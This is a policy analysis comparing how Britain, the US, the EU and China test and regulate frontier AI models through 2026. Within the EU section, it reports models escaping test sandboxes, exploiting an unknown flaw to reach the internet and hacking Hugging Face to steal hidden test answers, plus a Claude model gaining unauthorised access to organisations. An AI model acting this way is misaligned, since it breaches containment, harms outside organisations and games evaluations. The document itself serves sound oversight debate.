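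In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) gave the most detailed case for legislation. It praised the institute's work but stressed that the institute is not a regulator. Under voluntary cooperation, the institute may not see a model before release, hear about an incident, or get a company to act when their assessments differ. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and a power to halt a release. It also wanted protection for whistleblowers and controls on companies' internal use of powerful models, where most of the summer's accidents had happened.

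### Would compulsion cost cooperation?

The case for a legal right of access begins with the fact that a company can change its mind about cooperating. In April 2024 Politico reported that, months after the leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models, only Google DeepMind had given the institute any access before release. Cooperation has improved a great deal since then, but the companies still choose which version to send and how long the institute has to test it. A company might also quietly withdraw after an embarrassing report. The institute's testers know this, and even honest ones may soften a finding to protect the next evaluation. This pressure is a mild form of regulatory capture, and outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect.

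The opposite view is that companies share so much with the institute because it cannot punish them. OpenAI and Anthropic showed it unpublished details of their safeguards and let it watch their filters at work. A company that expected a fine for each flaw would have its lawyers review every file first and would hand over only what the law required. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes a similar argument, that becoming a regulator would endanger the testing institute's position as a trusted, independent technical body. The think tank has received large donations from Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, which rents computing power to OpenAI, but the argument is still sensible. The campaign group ControlAI disagrees and wants to turn the testing institute into the regulator, with power to enforce safety standards.

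The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The Tony Blair Institute also supports a narrow law on frontier AI, one that would leave details such as the terms of model access to a competent authority. ControlAI correctly says that the government has already promised to make the state's testing institute a statutory body. But the promise was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, and a statutory body does not necessarily have the power to give orders.

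Britain could also separate testing from enforcement. The law would require companies to provide models before release and report serious incidents. Another body would enforce those duties, and the institute would keep its technical role. The Huawei centre worked a little like this, in that its inspectors reported their findings and ministers decided how to respond. Companies would still trust the institute somewhat less, because a bad test result could reach the enforcer. But they already face a weaker version of this risk, since the institute briefs the prime minister.

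Earlier cases suggest that fears about compulsion are partly right. The FAA had legal power over Boeing, but its engineers still could not tell from the documents they received how MCAS worked. A statute can make a company hand over material much more easily than it can make the company's engineers helpful. On the other hand, Huawei cooperated largely because it feared losing its British customers. AI companies may have been generous with the institute partly because Labour had promised binding rules, and if so, they could become less generous as that promise fades. On balance, a minimum legal duty seems worth having, since it would matter most when a company had stopped cooperating, and companies could still offer more than it required.

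The harder objection is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. Google DeepMind is an exception, with its headquarters in London. Britain could require developers to grant access before selling to British customers, but a company might respond by launching there late or not at all. British law also could not override American export controls, such as those Washington briefly put on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026.

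### The Manchester Compact

That problem is the best argument for the approach of Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026. He wants international principles before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States and China, and Burnham hopes to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact".

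Burnham announced the plan to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, the day after receiving a letter from the institute. de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They thought, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control it. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Whatever becomes of the compact, a short letter from civil servants helped to change what a prime minister said in public, which shows that in-house expertise can have influence without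 legal authority.

The compact would have four parts:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

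The second and third would give the institute much of what it now gets only by invitation. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggested that the experts might be embedded in the AI companies. Embedded staff could see a model while its developers were still training it, and could more easily ask for things the company had not thought to offer. They could also come to think like their hosts. Much would depend on who paid them and whether they could publish without permission. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work, and asked whether the companies would accept these principles. Burnham replied that the principles had come partly from conversations with the companies, and that even some people in the laboratories wanted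 governments to intervene.

A compact would bind governments at most, so each would still need some way to make its own companies comply. If the United States signed and then passed a law, the institute's access would be far more secure than Parliament could make it, but if it signed and did nothing, Britain would have spent a year negotiating and would still rely on the companies' goodwill. Britain could pursue both a compact and its own law, and having the law already in force might make its proposal more credible. Burnham has asked companies to work with the institute in the meantime and offered its expertise to other countries. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

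## The United States, 2023 to 2026: a testing centre without legal authority

Because most of the leading AI companies are American, the US government can order them to withdraw a model, which Britain can't do. It did so in June 2026, through the Commerce Department. The department also employs some of the government's best AI testers, but they had no authority to issue the order themselves, and their findings seem to have counted for little in the decision.

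### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in NIST, the standards agency that had once relied on the NSA to judge cryptography. NIST does not regulate companies, so the institute needed their consent to test anything. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), their agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for making the testing public, and other frontier developers had not signed similar ones.

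President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes the renaming as a turn towards "innovation" over "safety". According to Transformer, the testing went on much as before. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

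On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements.

Companies often gave the testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allowed tests on classified systems, with specialists from other agencies taking part. CAISI therefore had good access, but the companies could end it at any time.

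Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had wanted to beat China by innovating without guardrails. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the agreements from its website without explanation.

### Skilled testers on a small budget

CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what people intend. According to Transformer, CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. It has less than a third as many staff as the British institute.

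CAISI's budget for 2026 is about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The budget will fall by a third when the loan runs out unless Congress replaces it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives the budget as $10 million a year, which seems to leave out the loan.

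The testers' reputation is easier to establish than their results. In their mid-2026 system cards, the companies do not credit CAISI with finding any flaws. CAISI may have found less than the British testers, or it may have reported its findings privately.

Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, and Congress has never written its responsibilities into law. Officials created it, so they can rename it, redirect it or replace its head without anyone else's approval, and in 2026 they did all three.

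### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. According to Transformer, the White House had him removed four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. The Washington Post, as cited by the trade news site MeriTalk, reported that officials asked Burns to resign once they realised he had worked at Anthropic. The department, however, said it chose somebody else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

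Burns would have been judging his former employers' models, which is a reasonable ground for hesitating over such an appointment. Critics have raised the same worry about people who move between AI companies and government in Britain. But he could have stayed out of decisions about those companies, and a general ban on hiring from them would exclude many of the experts CAISI needs, including Christiano. The timing also suggests that politics played a part, because Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products only two months earlier.

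Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In May, Trump postponed signing an order on AI testing hours before its planned announcement. According to CyberScoop, the draft would have given agencies 90 days to test new models. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contains the provisions relevant to oversight.

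Clause 3(a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure how good a model is at hacking. Trump gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA, its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to design the process and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

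If the test questions were public, a developer could train its model on them, and a hostile government could see which abilities worry the NSA. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold makes sense. Tech Policy Press objects that the order leaves the most important judgements to an agency built around secrecy, where they are hard to contest. The NSA's record with DES and Dual_EC_DRBG lends some support to this objection.

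Trump's order does not mention CAISI. The three lead departments had to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, when designing the tests, but neither official is on the list of those the NSA's director should consult before designating a model. The order roughly reverses the roles that Congress gave NIST and the NSA in cryptography in 1987.

The benchmark covers only hacking. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the government should also consider biological, chemical and nuclear dangers and a model's ability to speed up AI research. It recommends including models that a company uses internally and never releases. It adds that the process has no apparent role for outside evaluators, although government testers may struggle to keep up with the number of new models.

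**Clause 3(b)** sets up a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

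The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners. News reports often say they come before public release, which could be some time later. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered a week would still meet the terms. The order does not specify what happens if the tests go badly.

The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, the government defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. The order also provides no new money. In its favour, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) says that the order gives the government an "early look" at powerful models, though this applies only to companies that volunteer.

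Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This fits the order's opening promise not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation, but it protects companies less than it seems to, because it applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves whatever authority departments already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used some of it.

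### The halt to published reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The officials were increasingly concerned that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some in the administration thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

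Some secrecy about dangerous abilities is reasonable, but CAISI could have published general findings while keeping the sensitive details private, as the British institute does.

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the NSA's involvement but asked that it work alongside CAISI and that CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He argued that companies and outside researchers build on the findings, and that the DeepSeek evaluations helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. In early November CAISI was still not publishing, according to ABC News.

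### The ban on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are versions of the same model. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards, some of which Mythos lacks. Anthropic routes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology from Fable to a different model, Opus 4.8. According to Fortune (2026), about 200 invited firms had access to Mythos for cybersecurity work in early June.

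On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop giving any foreign national access to either model. Under export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The ban therefore covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune reported the next day. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, but the government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes.

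The government's concern came from a report by Amazon, whose researchers said they had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws that an attacker could exploit (Nextgov, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). Anthropic replied that this did not show Fable giving ordinary users the more sensitive hacking abilities the company reserved for Mythos. The dispute was therefore partly about how much a user could do with Fable after bypassing its safeguards, which is the kind of question CAISI's staff know how to test.

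They seem to have tested the model only days before the ban, and Transformer concludes that their work had little influence on what happened. By its account, the decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department issued the order, apparently had less influence. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

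The department cleared Mythos first and kept the restrictions on Fable. Mythos has fewer safeguards, but only invited organisations could use it, and officials were most worried about broad access to the technology. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that neither model needed an export licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He said publicly that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune). Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. But Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had also been pressing the department to reopen access, so we can't tell how much the technical changes influenced the decision.

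According to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*, Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that's right, the government's own experts did not share the alarm that led to the ban. But they may have reached this view only after the ban began, and a safeguard can be strong in general and still have the hole Amazon found. CAISI could have cleared this up by publishing its results, but three days before the ban officials had told it to stop publishing, so the public had only Anthropic's summary of the tests.

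The ban is easier to defend than the way officials reached it, because an 18-day suspension is reversible and the harm from a serious cyberattack might not be. But a ban based on nationality addressed the danger poorly, since an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, complained that the controls restricted only organisations that badly needed to test their own systems. The department probably used export law because it had no statute designed for suspending an unsafe model, like the one the FAA has for aircraft.

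### How the government handled GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was delayed but never banned. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its first release to a few trusted partners, and officials approved the partners one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The full release followed on 9 July, after the government had worked closely with the company, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Transformer reports that CAISI was again only peripherally involved in the delay and the approval.

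OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. Gao quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls this a system of "soft compliance" and argues that a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. This is plausible, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The government got much of the control that a licensing system would give it, but without published criteria or any requirement to consult its own testers.

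Five Democratic senators later wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and what had justified the controls on Anthropic. They wanted clear rules instead of directives that kept changing.

### The unpublished August framework

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework on time, and the next day it briefed a group of AI companies. It did not publish the document. What outsiders know comes mostly from people who were briefed and spoke anonymously to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, its main terms are as follows:

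- A covered model is closed (the developer keeps the weights private), has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open-weight models are exempt.
- Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days, and officials encouraged them to send versions as close to release as possible.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
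- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, confirm the exemption with three sources of their own. The exemption is understandable, because open models are still less capable than the best closed ones and the government has little hold over the Chinese companies that make many of them. But testing before release is more valuable for open models, because a developer cannot recall one that people have already downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they were considering whether to include open models.

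Asking for nearly finished models makes the test results more likely to apply to what customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what testers find. The FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX, when Boeing's hazard analysis arrived too late to influence the design.

A late review also does not cover the months when a company may use a new model internally. Nolan thinks the limits on employees' access might help here, if they apply to the developer's own staff. That would be a real restriction on companies, but the wording Axios reports could equally refer to government employees, since the June order called for protection against insiders who might steal a model.

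A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast information just because it was unclassified (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). That is true, but it does not justify secrecy. Publishing the hacking tests might help an adversary, but publishing the review procedure probably would not.

The companies helped to shape it. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported on the morning of the briefing that they had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the draft was an early one.

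People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs have criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter federal rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the process a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's approach. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency in charge, one whose work people can see and question. The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported.

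Secrecy also makes the framework harder to improve. Outsiders found the weaknesses in the Clipper chip and in the NSA's random number generator because the government had let them see enough of each to examine it. Nobody outside the briefings can examine the August framework in the same way.

### Testers who answer to the White House

In September, after several reports of AI agents escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Early in October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*) and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and by then the testing centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation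 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, according to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

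The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect the remaining staff. CAISI still had no permanent head. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

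The coordination argument is partly convincing. In June CAISI had tested a model that the White House was about to force offline, but the people deciding seem to have paid little attention to CAISI. They might find it harder to ignore testers in the same building. The British institute appears to have more influence, perhaps because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to Trump could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

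Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please AI companies, though there is no public evidence that it has. Outsiders would probably not find out, because the centre no longer publishes, and no statute protects its testers if their results are unwelcome. Even RAND, a separate corporation, nearly lost half its budget in 1961 after it disappointed the Air Force.

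## The European Union and China, 2023 to 2026: legal powers and the staff to use them

Companies in the European Union and China must by law answer officials' questions, whereas British and American officials test AI models by agreement with the companies. EU officials can demand a model's weights, and China has reviewed chatbots before their public launch since 2023. But the EU unit that would study the weights has only about 40 people, and Chinese reviewers mostly seem to check whether a chatbot gives politically acceptable answers.

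### What the Commission can demand

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to Nemko Digital, a compliance firm. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

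Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

- request information and documents, and fine a company that refuses;
- demand access to a model in order to evaluate it;
- require a company to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it;
- fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives both figures for the maximum fine, a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

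The power to demand access goes further than anything the British institute has. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for source code, weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. They can also make the company switch off the logs of their activity, so that it can't learn which tests they ran and prepare the next model for them. The company has to meet a deadline, whereas the British inspectors of Huawei's equipment waited about seven years for the complete source code.

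Before fining a company, the Commission opens formal proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings, lets it see the evidence, and gives it at least 21 days to reply. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. The United States had no such procedure in June 2026, when it used export law to force Anthropic's models offline. The EU does not license models, so a developer can release one without prior approval.

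The AI Office would rather not use these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves compulsion for cases where these are not enough. This is sensible, because engineers explain more in a conversation than in a lawyer's letter, but it requires officials who can understand the technical details.

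### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, though it has no law to enforce. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that the Office's safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

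Pay is one reason for the shortage. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that recent job adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000. The British institute's usual range is roughly $88,000 to $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used. EU staff pay very little tax, which narrows the gap, but leading AI companies can offer technical staff more than a million dollars.

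The Office also has to hire EU citizens, which rules out most of the world's AI researchers, including British and American ones. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two Office staff left for the British institute in 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until July 2026.

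The European Commission expects to hire about 40 more people for enforcement during 2027, if the budget allows. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), it advertises for people who can attack models, secure their weights or assess biological and chemical dangers. It also wants lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so fewer than 40 of the recruits will be technical. They will start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. Staff who have to leave after six years may well look for work at the companies they used to supervise, although conflict-of-interest rules apply to the posts.

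Outside experts make up for some of this. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms and can alert the Office to new risks. The citizenship rule does not apply to them, so the panel includes the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and two Americans. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. The group is strong, but its members have other jobs and cannot spend weeks reading one company's records.

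The Office can also hire outside evaluators. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, mostly with tests for particular dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. This safeguard is reasonable, but it could exclude some of the best candidates. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the panel, runs Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The rule does not automatically disqualify experts with such ties, so officials will have to weigh their experience against their links to the industry.

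### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Office's first serious test began in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web, they did this to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic said a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

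The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, and asked additional questions of companies with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office judged insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

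On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had apparently not yet demanded access to either company's models.

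An escape does not by itself prove that a company broke the law. The Act requires a provider to assess and reduce serious risks, so investigators would have to find out what each company expected its model could do and what it did to contain the model. They would need the risk assessment as it stood before the test, the design of the test environment, and the logs of what the model did and when anyone noticed. They would also need to establish whether the incident harmed anyone in the EU, which the Commission has asked about, and whether the company reported it promptly.

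Deciding whether the precautions were adequate would be harder. OpenAI could argue that nobody can guard against a software flaw that nobody knows about. An investigator experienced in cybersecurity might answer that a company testing a model's hacking skills should expect it to find unknown flaws, and should add a second barrier or cut the internet connection. Both arguments are plausible without the details, so to choose between them the Office needs someone who can read the test environment's configuration and say what a careful engineer would have done. Its cybersecurity staff are probably better suited to this than to most questions about frontier AI.

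### Does the Act cover tests?

The companies may never have to argue about engineering, because Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers say the Commission therefore has no authority over the summer's incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The New York Times also described them as a murky area for enforcement.

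The Commission has several possible answers. One, according to Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The wording of Article 55 supports this reading, because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, a 2025 paper on the Act's exceptions, warns researchers against assuming that they are exempt.

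Article 2 also excludes tests in real-world conditions from its exemption. I don't expect an argument based on this rule to succeed. Although a hacked company is part of the real world, the Act defines such a test as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and OpenAI intended its models to stay inside.

The Commission's position would be stronger for a model that was already on sale when it escaped, since the exemption covers only the period before a model goes on sale. For a model the company had never released, the lawyers may well be right. The Act would then not cover the stage at which the summer's accidents happened, and more staff at the AI Office would not change that. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier story reporting that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under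 the Act. OpenAI may have thought the Act applied, or its lawyers may simply have been cautious.

### How China reviews a chatbot

China regulated generative AI earlier and with a different purpose. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the Chinese public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any general chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship, runs the process:

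1. The company tests its training data and its model against an official standard, or hires an assessor to do so, and writes a report.
2. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and test the service themselves.
4. The national CAC makes the final decision and adds approved services to a public list.

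The Cyberspace Administration of China had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025. The Interim Measures also let officials inspect a service later and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms.

The tests cover 31 risks, which the 2024 version of the standard sorts into five groups. The first is violations of "core socialist values", which includes inciting people to overthrow the state and harming the country's image, as well as terrorism and obscenity. The other four are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

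A company needs at least 2,000 test questions and must test its model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything about politics.

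These thresholds are better at catching common faults than rare, disastrous ones. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass that part of the test, even if one of them were a usable recipe for a nerve agent. Under the standard, companies should watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these abilities.

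There is little evidence about the officials' own tests. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with people in the industry, that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions, many of them about political topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said it failed the first time without a clear explanation and asked other companies what to change. The CAC does not publish its test results, the number of testers it has or what expertise they have. Its testers may also check for dangerous abilities in private.

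In September 2025 the US government's CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek offers its chatbot to the Chinese public, so the CAC's review applied to it. CAISI works for a rival government, and its result may not apply to DeepSeek's own website, which can have extra filters. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a company can satisfy Chinese reviewers without building strong safeguards against misuse.

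### China's laboratories and standards bodies

China has people who study dangerous AI abilities, but it is unclear how much influence they have over the CAC's reviews. The chatbot standard came from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. In September 2025 the committee published a new version of its AI safety framework, with more attention to loss of control and weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, also tests models and helps write standards.

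The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most relevant research. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, reported tests of Chinese and foreign models for hacking, biological and chemical knowledge, deception, self-replication and other dangers. None of the models crossed the researchers' "red lines", though many reached a lower warning level, particularly for their ability to persuade people. The laboratory also builds large models, so its testers have colleagues who know how to train one, which most Western government testers lack. But building models also gives the laboratory an interest in how people judge Chinese models.

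Several of these bodies belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presented in early 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American institutes. The association is a network of existing organisations and has mainly represented China abroad. It has no known power to test a company's model before release.

Chinese law is moving towards broader safety rules. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news outlet ifeng. The 2023 measures apply only to services for the public, so they leave out training and internal testing, a gap similar to the one lawyers see in the EU's AI Act. The new standards could cover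 both stages, but how well they address the gap will depend largely on whether they include specific tests for dangerous abilities or only a general request that companies pay attention to them.

### Compulsion and voluntary access

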